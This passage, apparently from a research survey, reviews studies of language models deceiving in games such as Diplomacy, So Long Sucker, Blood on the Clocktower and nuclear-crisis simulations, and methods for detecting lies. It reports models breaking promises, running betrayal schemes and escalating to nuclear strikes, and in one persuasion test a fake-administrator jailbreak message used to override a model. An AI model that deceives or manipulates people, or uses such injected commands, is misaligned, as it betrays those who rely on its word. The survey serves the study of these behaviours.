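To check the judges, the researchers had three copies of GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness, assess the same 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, so they closed half the gap between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. This is moderate agreement, and only between copies of the same model. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts check the team's program for finding broken commitments, about half of its flags were wrong.

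Broken promises of neutrality are probably the best evidence of betrayal in this data. To break one, a model generally has to order a unit to do something it agreed not to do, so failed supports and idle units cannot explain many of these cases. The models broke between 10% and 30% of these promises. Judging errors and forgetfulness by the models could account for some of those, but this range is still a better guide to how often the models betrayed someone than the overall range of 35% to 51%.

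The diaries could show more directly whether a broken promise was a mistake or a betrayal, because the models had to write down whether they intended to keep their agreements. A model that wrote "I will support Munich" and then gave a useless order made a mistake. If it wrote that it would ignore the agreement, it broke the promise on purpose, although it might have decided to do so only after making it. The judges' prompts contained the promises and the orders but not the diaries.

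### Two games in which Kimi-K2 made a deal

One of Kimi-K2's games shows what the promise tracker can miss. In autumn 1906, the model, playing France, told Italy to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice or face war. In return it offered to send a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. The offer was bad for Italy because Tuscany borders Rome, but Italy accepted and did everything France asked. In spring 1908, Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that moving from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings and prepare for further expansion, and then it attacked.

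The diary entry shows that Kimi-K2 attacked on purpose, but not whether it had already planned the attack in 1906, so the original offer may or may not have been a lie. The promise tracker would probably have missed the betrayal, because it compared each promise only with the next set of orders, and the attack came three turns later.

In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey agreed, although it could still have defended itself, and Russia took the city and then attacked Ankara. By autumn 1905 Turkey had one fleet left. Russia asked it to disband the fleet in exchange for an honourable exit, and Kimi-K2 agreed and passed on intelligence about Italy as a parting gift.

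Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. But Kimi-K2 also had a strong position in the first game and a weak one in the second, so the two games cannot show whether it was responding to the other model's ability or to the number of armies on its border.

### Changing an enemy's mind

The researchers also used their replay method to test persuasion. They set up a 1920 position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in a single turn of negotiation. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini each played Turkey, trying each of six persuasion methods 20 times.

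Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had little effect. Lies and apologies worked noticeably better, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. The most effective method was a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model ignore its normal instructions. Turkey sent a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey and reply "Yes, my liege." This succeeded 31% of the time and moved the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. GPT-4.1-mini could hardly change anyone's rating without the jailbreak.

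A human player would not take the fake command seriously, but a language model receives its real instructions and its opponents' messages as text in the same prompt, and Mistral-Small sometimes failed to tell them apart. Duffy and colleagues did not warn it about such tricks or test them on any other model, so stronger models may be much harder to fool.

An attempt counts as a success in this test whenever a player stops rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the rating moves only one step, to "unfriendly". When Wongkamjan and colleagues measured Cicero's persuasion, they looked for changes in players' orders. This test does not show whether anyone changed their orders, so by that standard it does not show whether the lies persuaded anyone. The apologies may have been no more sincere than the lies, since the researchers had told the model which method to use.

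### How models' messages differ from people's

Li and colleagues compared models with people at the same point in the same conversations. They took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games on webDiplomacy and had each of three small models write a reply to the last message. They then counted how often people and models used each of the study's eight negotiation tactics.

The researchers did the counting with Qwen3-8B, a small language model they chose after comparing several models with three expert readers on 128 messages. Its results matched the experts' closely for obvious tactics such as apologies and compliments, but less closely for personal thoughts.

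Magistral, the largest of the three models with 24 billion parameters, was the most like people. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, was the least like them. It differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information, which is surprising for a model trained to reason. All three had trouble matching the way people share personal thoughts and reassure each other.

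Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 messages from phases in which the human player went on to gain centres. The models' use of tactics became more like that of people, especially for rapport, compliments and apologies. The models did not play full games, so it is unknown whether writing more like successful human players would help them win.

The human games suggest that the tactics might help players gain centres, but the evidence is weak. All eight tactics correlated with gaining more centres in the same year, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and rapport (0.20). A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

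Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers, even when Li and colleagues compared players with the same number of centres. But the tactics may be a result of success as well as a cause, since players with a healthy alliance have more to discuss. Apologies had a correlation of 0.18 with gaining centres, more likely because players often apologise after taking a neighbour's centre than because apologising helps them take more.

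The tactics also don't distinguish true messages from false ones, so a player who discusses a joint attack and then carries it out looks the same in this data as one who uses the discussion to set a trap.

### Who was winning, and who was lying

The best-known account of general models playing Diplomacy is *AI Diplomacy*, which the technology publication Every released in June 2025, before the benchmark came out. Alex Duffy, the lead researcher, built the games for Every, which broadcast them online. Eighteen models took part, seven per game, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. The article's main finding was that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray. OpenAI's o3 won by scheming, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over winning.

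According to the ElevenReader version of Every's text, o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before it attacked. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* gives the duration as more than 40 turns, or at least 20 game years, and reports that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when this guaranteed defeat.

Duffy and colleagues' later measurements partly support the description of Claude. As most models gained supply centres, they increasingly rated the other players as enemies. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception, and Every reported that its attitude softened as it grew stronger. However, these are the model's private ratings and do not measure how often it kept its word.

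In later standings, the leading models score close together. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Pro is first with 60%, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 57%. AFM-4.5B is last with 31%. CodeSOTA describes the figures as each model's best public result on a common scale but does not explain what they measure, so a lead of two or three points means little.

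A comparison that the user sensho posted in September 2026 included newer models and had the opposite result from Every's games. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead without lying much, and the Claude models lied and betrayed the most. The post is the only source for this result. Before relying on it, readers would want to know how many games the models played, what instructions their prompts contained, and whether sensho counted only deliberate lies or every broken promise.

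The two accounts of Claude do not necessarily conflict. More than a year separates them, and models released under the same name can behave very differently. The prompts may also have differed, and even a small change in prompts had large effects in Duffy and colleagues' experiments. In the one-round games that Shi and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to the average model.

### Whether lying wins games

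Even if winners lie more, lying may not be why they win. Strong players survive longer, border more neighbours and have more units to attack with, so they get more chances to betray someone. A model eliminated in 1905 cannot keep up a false alliance for 40 turns, so the most impressive deceptions will tend to come from winners, even if they would have won without lying.

o3 had another advantage. It continued to give valid orders when it had many units, while most other models made more mistakes as they grew. If o3 had depended mainly on deceiving people, it should have lost ground when nobody could send messages. Instead, its lead over Kimi-K2 was at least as large in silence. The opponents in that test were weak enough to beat without tricks, so deception may have mattered more in Every's games, where o3 faced other leading models.

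The promise tracker does not show a link between broken promises and success either. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises and scored only about a point less than Kimi-K2, which broke the most. Mistral-Small broke nearly half its promises and had one of the lowest scores in the benchmark. Four models are too few to rule out a link, but Cicero also won most of its games against people while, as Lee reports, being less deceptive than they were.

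A player who rarely lies may still be good at lying. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) organised a series of 386 games of *Blood on the Clocktower*, a game like Werewolf in which a secret team has to bluff to survive. GPT-6 Astra came first. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) puts its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at 430 Elo points. If sensho's result is right, GPT-6 Astra probably lied little in Diplomacy because it did not need to, or because it predicted that lying would lose it allies.

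Researchers cannot tell from a model's rate of lying whether betrayal helps it. To test this, they could take a position in which a model has just made a promise and replay it many times, making the model keep the promise in half the games and letting it choose freely in the rest. Both groups of games would start with the same units, allies and opportunities. The harness can already replay single turns with little compute, but these games would have to continue for several game years, because a betrayal often brings immediate gains and the loss of trust comes later.

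## Other games in which models say one thing and do another

When a model breaks a promise in Diplomacy, it may have lied, changed its mind, written the order wrongly or forgotten what it said. Simpler games make these causes easier to separate. In some, only the players' current actions are secret. In others, players hide which team they belong to or what they plan to do to their allies.

### Announcing one action and choosing another

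In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two rival nuclear powers through a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it would do and privately chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time.

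The models chose from descriptions of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see. He counted an announcement as matching the action taken if their numbers were within 50 points.

| Model | Action matched | Action was harsher | Action was milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
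| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's actions matched its announcements less often at higher stakes. Below 200 points, where actions stop short of any nuclear explosion, 84% matched. Between 200 and 500 points, only 27% matched and 70% were harsher than announced. Above 500 points, 40% matched and 60% were harsher. In a summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne describes this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

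Some of this change comes from the measurement. The milder options are close together on the scale, so a model that announced military exercises (40) and launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as matching its announcement. The nuclear options are far apart, so a model that announced a tactical nuclear strike (450) and attacked a base in the enemy's homeland (575) would not match, even though these options are neighbours. Payne also sorted the results by action rather than announcement. Few options are harsher than those above 500, so a mismatch there almost had to mean that Claude had announced something milder.

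It is also unclear whether these announcements could have deceived anyone. According to Payne's description of the decision process, a player saw its opponent's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action. A false announcement would therefore have come too late to mislead the opponent about that action, although it could affect how the opponent read later announcements. Elsewhere, Payne contradicts this by describing the announcements as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first description is right, the mismatches are broken commitments, but few of them can have deceived the opponent.

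Some of Claude's private reasoning shows intent to mislead. Before one sudden escalation, it wrote that its rival probably expected restraint because of Claude's previous responses, and that it would exploit this mistake. Here Claude relied more on its past actions than on anything it had announced.

### Play under a deadline

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point whoever held more territory would win. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

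| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

There are too few games to be sure of these reversals. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2's change in play is more convincing. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and the average level of its actions rose from 78 to 200. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's hardly changed.

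On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind and had no future turn to recover, so it launched a limited nuclear strike and won. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which restraint is much less valuable in the final round.

But the games with deadlines also had more alarming prompts. One told the players that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Another warned that defeat would mean the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

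In one game, an accident can be mistaken for a betrayal. GPT-5.2 had often announced more than it did, and Gemini expected it to hold back again. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. The software then randomly changed that choice to all-out nuclear war, to imitate accidents in real crises. The record shows GPT-5.2 starting that war, and Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, even though it had not chosen to escalate that far.

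### How the rules encouraged escalation

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, mainly criticizes these accidents. Once a player took any nuclear action, even a warning, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of making it one to three steps harsher, and it never made an action milder. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

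The critique also objects that the game rewarded aggression. On each turn, the player that chose the harsher action gained territory in proportion to how much harsher it was, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities also gained more territory after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In several scenarios, the prompts warned that backing down would bring further challenges or lose allies. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which is much less surprising under these rules than in a real crisis.

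A related criticism is that the Cold War setting steered the models. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another in that setting. This is a good reason to take the differences between models more seriously than the overall amount of escalation. But it does not rule out an effect of the prompts, because models may react differently to the same prompt. For example, Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the prompt for one of the two leaders called him unpredictable and gave him a style of "bravado".

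Other experiments confirm that wording can greatly affect what models do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models a single decision in the last round of a game, when retaliation was impossible. When victory was certain without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling it to reason only in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. GPT-5.2, which had been restrained in Payne's open-ended games, launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario.

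A model can make different decisions even when the wording is the same. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight. A single game between two models is therefore weak evidence of how either would play the next one.

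More detailed scenarios may also lead to less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a conflict over Taiwan and of a wider war between the United States, China and Russia. Nuclear use was usually limited, and stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common than decisive victories.

### Secret weapons and unwanted treaties

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models in 54 matches of a two-player war game. Each player tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. To launch the bomb, a player must find the enemy base, build a missile silo and collect 25 units of uranium. Players cannot see each other's uranium, and a launch stays secret until the end of the turn. If both launch on the same turn, both lose.

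A nuclear launch decided 46 of the 54 matches, and the loser launched in none of those 46. Ricci first called this a failure of deterrence but withdrew the description because the loser could not have known that a bomb was coming. The prompt may also have encouraged the race for a decisive victory, since it set the destruction of the enemy base as the goal and offered three points for a win but only one for a draw.

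The players sent 1,804 messages but agreed on very little:

| Proposal | Made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Peace, ending the match in a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ultimatum to surrender | 59 | 3 |

The software enforced every agreement, so players did not need to trust each other to keep one. They had other reasons to refuse. A ceasefire prohibited ordinary attacks but still allowed the bomb, so it mainly helped whoever was closer to launching. Agreeing to peace meant giving up the chance to win.

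In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 uranium and a working silo, and demanded a draw. It actually had 24, one too few to launch. GLM 5.2 had 11, believed the threat and accepted. It had reason to doubt the claim, because a player that could launch at once would probably do so for three points rather than take one for a draw. Still, DeepSeek needed only one more unit, so GLM 5.2 may have been right to accept. DeepSeek may have been lying, mistaken or predicting what it would have by the time GLM 5.2 read the message.

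Ricci also compared players' messages with their actions. When players built a silo, they mentioned nuclear matters in only 14% of their messages and talked calmly about the economy or peaceful development in 36%. They announced 41% of the tanks they built and 48% of their nuclear launches. This suggests that they concealed preparations for a launch but not the launch itself. Announcing a launch did not help the opponent, who would read the message only on the next turn, after the match was over.

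The silence about silos may be strategic, but Ricci notes that a model could also simply have left them out of a short message. The evidence that losing players bluffed is weaker. Ricci counted threats and boasts in 28% of losers' messages near the end of a match and in 27% of winners'. A losing player's threat could also be sincere if the player doesn't know it is losing.

### Allies who must eventually be betrayed

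In 1950, John Nash and three other game theorists invented So Long Sucker, a game for four players that only one can win. Players capture chips and can give them to one another, and a player who runs out is eliminated unless someone gives them a chip. Everyone needs allies, but the winner eventually has to betray them. The board shows what each player has done, so the main secret is what each player intends to do to its allies.

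Four models played 162 games of So Long Sucker in January 2026. Their win rates changed dramatically with the length of the game:

| Model | Three chips each, about 17 turns | Seven chips each, about 54 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B shared the remaining wins in the short games and won none of the long ones.

Gemini often won the long games with a scheme it called an "alliance bank". It offered to hold another player's chips and promised to return them later. Once it had enough chips, it broke that promise and announced that the bank was closed. The name made a one-sided gift look like a neutral arrangement, and Gemini avoided many outright false statements by describing what it was doing in such terms.

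The experimenter concluded that short tests underestimate how well capable models can deceive. A long game gives a player more time to win trust and exploit it, but also gives weaker players more time to lose track of the position. One person who played against Kimi K2 reported that it was repeatedly wrong about who held which chips and claimed to have eliminated players who were still in the game. Gemini's success may therefore owe as much to its opponents' confusion as to its own lies. There were only four models, and three of them were weak in long games, so the win rates don't show how much each factor contributed.

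The models could also write thoughts that the other players did not see. In 107 cases, these contradicted what the model told other players, which looks more like lying than a change of mind. For example, one model planned to ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but publicly invited Yellow to work with it.

GPT-OSS never used this private channel in 146 games, so the count cannot show how often it lied. The experimenter suggested that it was producing plausible promises without keeping track of whether they were true. That is possible, but GPT-OSS may have had a plan without writing it down.

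In 16 games against three copies of itself, Gemini never mentioned an alliance bank. Instead, the copies referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. The experimenter thought Gemini exploited weak opponents but cooperated with players it expected to cooperate in return. Alternatively, all four copies may have tended to suggest the same plan and then kept repeating it. Four copies of a model must average a 25% win rate whatever they do to each other, so their roughly equal win rates of about 25% are not evidence of fairness.

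### Lying for a secret team

In Blood on the Clocktower, each player belongs to a good or an evil team. Only the evil players know who is on which team. Every day the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the leader of the evil team, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

Patel filled each team with copies of one model. This may have helped the evil teams keep their stories consistent, since each player could predict what its teammates would say. GPT-6 Astra's rating lead over Claude Opus 4.6 means that it would win about 92% of their games. The ratings cover both sides, so they combine skill at lying with skill at catching liars and working with teammates.

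In one game, GPT-6 Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil. An evil teammate who did not need to stay alive to be useful privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team, played by Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and a good player with the power to check confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The good players then trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and the evil team won.

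In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the evil players would secretly become the new Demon if the first one died. That player joined the calls to execute the Demon. It also persuaded the group that if the game continued afterwards, they should execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint and agreed to the plan, even though the good team would lose at once if the Saint was executed. The evil player had accused the Demon truthfully but deceived the others by letting them believe that the game could continue only if they had executed the wrong player.

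These games show that recent models can plan a deception together and adapt it as new information appears. They are much weaker evidence of whether the models are inclined to deceive. The rules assign some players to the evil team, which can hardly win without deception, so a model that confessed would be failing at its task. Everyone also knows that some players will lie. People who bluff well in such games may be honest elsewhere.

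A broken promise in Diplomacy or So Long Sucker is stronger evidence than Payne's announcements. Payne's models had to announce something on every turn, but the rules of these two games let a player promise something else, say nothing or keep its word. The evidence is strongest when a private plan shows that the player never meant to keep the promise. Even then, the model may have lied because its instructions told it to win.

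### Letting models choose the deceptive role

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players decide whether to join the deceptive side. Five players go on a series of missions, and before each one they secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. Cooperators try to complete the mission. Defectors learn who chose which role and earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without the cooperators catching them. Players also talk and vote on whether to accuse someone.

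The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models, none newer than 2025. They used the same rules with ten stories, including a fantasy adventure, a hospital and an insurance company. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated.

| Model | Average | Lowest theme | Highest theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 74% (criminal) | 100% (several) |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 57% (criminal) | 99% (insurance) |
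| o4-mini | 78% | 39% (finance) | 100% (company takeover) |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 12% (fantasy) | 96% (military) |
| Gemma3-27B | 53% | 12% (criminal, policing) | 100% (insurance) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% (finance, fantasy) | 29% (hospital) |

Claude defected mainly in the fantasy and criminal themes. In the criminal theme, cooperators carry out a crime and defectors side with undercover police, so defecting may not be the less ethical choice. Gemma3-27B always cooperated when the story was about insurance but rarely when it was about policing, although the rules were the same. Gemma3-27B's choices are hard to explain by a general willingness or refusal to deceive.

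Willingness to deceive was also separate from skill at it. Claude rarely defected but won nearly half of the games in which it did. The researchers altered some models to weaken their trained tendency to refuse requests. After this change, Gemma and DeepSeek defected much more often, but the altered models were worse at achieving their goals.

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to lie outright. But in their classification of successful deceptive messages, ten of the 12 models had none in the category for false statements. Most models mainly tried to influence the discussion, and some shifted blame onto others. However, each message could go into only one category, and a defector that falsely accuses an innocent player is usually lying too.

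### The same model in different games

Some models behaved quite consistently within a single game. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to defect in all ten of Olson and colleagues' themes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time in eight of them. In Payne's crises, Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war, with or without a deadline.

These habits did not carry over reliably to other games. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the deceptive role four times out of five in LieCraft, yet in Diplomacy it broke a smaller share of its promises than the other three models that Duffy and colleagues tracked. Gemini 3 Flash took turns with its copies in So Long Sucker, but against a copy in Payne's simulation, the game reached the nuclear options on the first turn. The simulation had only two players, and the harsher action gained territory, so they had little use for an ally.

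In Payne's simulation, two copies of Claude fought to a decisive result in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. The pairs had different scenarios and played only one game each, so the models' own tendencies may not explain the difference.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reluctance to defect is consistent with Claude Opus 5.5's skilful lying in Blood on the Clocktower, because Opus was a newer model and could not choose its team. To find out whether a model has a lasting tendency to deceive, researchers would need to test the same version in several games, with the same opponents and comparable instructions, and let it choose whether to make promises.

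## Recognising a false promise before the orders are revealed

A Diplomacy player can judge a promise by how the other player writes and by what that player would gain from breaking it. The games with Cicero showed that people are bad at this, and researchers have tried to build programs that do better.

### How allies write before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They counted two players as friends if they had supported each other repeatedly over at least three turns. A friendship ended in betrayal if it was followed by at least two hostile acts, such as invading the friend's territory. They paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of the game, and used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the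 victim was still cooperating.

Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. Over the whole friendship they were slightly more polite than their victims, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.09). As the attack approached, the betrayers became less polite and the victims became more polite. Victims also made more requests.

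These changes may reveal a plan to attack, but Niculae and colleagues also suggest that demands and elaborate plans can strain a friendship. If so, some betrayers had not yet decided to attack when they wrote the messages, and the cues reflect a cause of the betrayal.

The cues are weak. A program that used them could distinguish friendships that would break down from those that would last 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common kind. A second program was built to identify the turn just before the last friendly act. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every turn.

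The researchers say their program did better than the victims, who did not see the betrayal coming. But they had selected only cases in which the victim kept cooperating. Players who noticed the danger and stopped helping are not in the data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people spot betrayal.

### Why lies are hard to learn from

A betrayal is visible on the board, but only the sender knows whether a message was a lie. Denis Peskov and colleagues, in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), had the players in 12 games label each message they sent as true or false, and say whether they believed each message they received. The players labelled 842 of the 17,289 messages they sent, about 5%, as lies.

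A program that called every message true would be right 95% of the time but would catch no lies. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, the average of a program's F-scores on lies and on true messages. Calling everything true gives a macro F1 of about 0.49. Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *PU-Lie*, tried seven methods on Peskov's data, and four of them scored 0.51 or less. The best method, which treats the messages that nobody marked as lies as a mixture of true and false ones, scored 0.60. If its F-score on true messages was about 0.95, its F-score on lies was about 0.25.

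Because lies are rare, a detector can also raise more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose it catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of true messages. Among 1,000 messages with 50 lies, it will flag 40 lies and 95 true messages, so about seven in ten of its warnings will be wrong.

The wording of a single message may not help much either, because a player can write "I'll support you into Kiel" whether or not they mean it. A good liar also tells the truth most of the time, so the false promise comes after a series of promises that the liar kept.

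### Working out who would profit

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, added the speaker's incentives to the evidence. Their program, CTRL-D, looks for offers that are too good to be true:

1. It translates a message into the orders that the speaker promises to give and the orders that the speaker wants from the listener.
2. It uses Cicero's networks to estimate what the listener would otherwise do, and considers what the speaker might do instead of keeping the promise.
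3. It estimates both players' future scores under different combinations of these orders, and uses them to calculate three measures called Bait, Switch and Edge.
4. A neural network combines the three measures with a numerical summary of the message's wording and decides whether the message is a lie.

Suppose England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has one in the English Channel. England offers to support a French army from Picardy into Belgium if the French fleet leaves the Channel. France had planned to keep the fleet there. England could break its promise by moving into the Channel itself. The expected scores might be as follows:

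| French fleet | English fleet | France's score | England's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Supports France | 20% | 16% |
| Stays | Supports France | 17% | 14% |
| Leaves | Moves to the Channel | 9% | 22% |
| Stays | Moves to the Channel | 14% | 13% |

Bait is what the listener gains by accepting an honest offer. Here it is 20 − 17, or 3 points. Switch is what the listener loses if it accepts and the speaker breaks the promise, which is 20 − 9, or 11 points. Edge is what a dishonest speaker gains if the listener accepts, which is 22 − 13, or 9 points. In general,

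$$\text{Bait} = u_L(\hat a_L, \hat a_S) - u_L(a_L, \hat a_S)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_L(\hat a_L, \hat a_S) - u_L(\hat a_L, a_S)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_S(\hat a_L, a_S) - u_S(a_L, a_S)$$

Here *u* is the expected score of the listener (*L*) or the speaker (*S*), *â* stands for the proposed orders, and *a* for the orders each player might give instead. All three measures are positive in the example, so France should be suspicious.

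Bait, Switch and Edge do not use the 16% that England would get by keeping its word. If an honest deal were worth 24% to England, it would have no reason to cheat, but all three would be the same. They measure how much harm a broken promise would do and whether a cheat would benefit from the listener's trust, but not directly whether the speaker is better off cheating.

### What the program catches and misses

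The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 of Peskov's messages, including 80 lies. They compared it with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which received the message, the board and Cicero's prediction of the speaker's orders. In one version, Llama judged directly whether the speaker was being deceptive. In the other, it compared the predicted orders with the promised ones and flagged the message if at least half differed.

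| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 96% | 30% |
| Llama, direct judgement | 10% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing orders | 15% | 7% |

CTRL-D caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm, over a promise that Germany kept even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. Llama's direct judgements flagged 45.5% of all the messages and were little better than chance, since 8% of the messages were lies and random flags would have been right that often. Llama tended to treat any difference between a promise and Cicero's prediction as deception, even though a player usually has several reasonable moves.

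CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal for it to evaluate. These included false excuses, claims of friendship and remarks such as "I'm not sure yet." The other 20 contained proposals, and correcting its translations by hand let it catch about five of them. Only about a third of all the lies in Peskov's data contain a word for a move, such as "support" or "attack", so a method based on orders will miss many lies however well it translates.

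Wongkamjan and colleagues say they wanted high recall, so that CTRL-D would prompt players to stop and think about suspicious offers, but it achieved high precision instead. A warning therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a message is honest. Among the 980 messages CTRL-D did not flag, 6.2% were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. The comparison also did not include a version of CTRL-D without Bait, Switch and Edge, so we can't tell how much they added to what the network learned from the wording.

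In a second test, on games from Meta's collection, human reviewers agreed with 73% of CTRL-D's warnings. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so they were checking for broken commitments rather than lies.

### An adviser at the player's side

Cicero's planner gives less weight to promises that the speaker would gain by breaking, so the orders it recommends reflect a judgement about whom to trust, even when it issues no warning. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) used Cicero as an adviser, called Pholus, to test whether such recommendations help people.

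Forty-one people played 12 games, with two to five of them in each. Some were experienced, and others had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, the researchers randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Pholus updated its advice whenever the player sent a message.

| Advice accepted | Moves | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

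Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they received both suggested moves and suggested messages. Moves alone also seemed to help, but messages alone were slightly harmful. The effects were small. In the study's statistical model, having no advice lowered a player's result by about 0.05 centres a turn, or one centre over 20 turns.

Gu and colleagues conclude that advice lets novices compete with experienced players. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and the others finished with more centres than they started with. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If each novice had a 50% chance of elimination, about the rate for all players, at most one of the five would be eliminated about 19% of the time. The model also estimates a single effect of advice for all players, so it cannot show whether novices benefited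 more than experienced players.

The researchers also infer that reading advice can help players who do not follow it, because players did better with advice even though they rejected most of it. But a player can follow advice without formally accepting it. At the start of a turn, 80% of novices' individual orders already matched Pholus's suggestions, and about 70% still did at the end. Many players also rewrote its suggested messages in their own words. The study did not separately measure the results of players who saw the advice and did something else, so it does not show whether unfollowed advice helps.

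One example shows why a player might ignore the messages Pholus suggests. After Italy took Warsaw from Russia, Russia asked why. Pholus suggested excuses, including "I thought you were lying". Italy ignored them and asked Turkey to support its unit in Warsaw. Turkey did, and Italy kept the city.

### Language models as lie detectors

Llama's many false alarms may reflect a bias that other AI models share. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) describes a study led by Michigan State University in which AI judges were much less accurate than people at detecting lies. People tended to assume that others were honest, while the AI judges were often biased towards calling statements lies.

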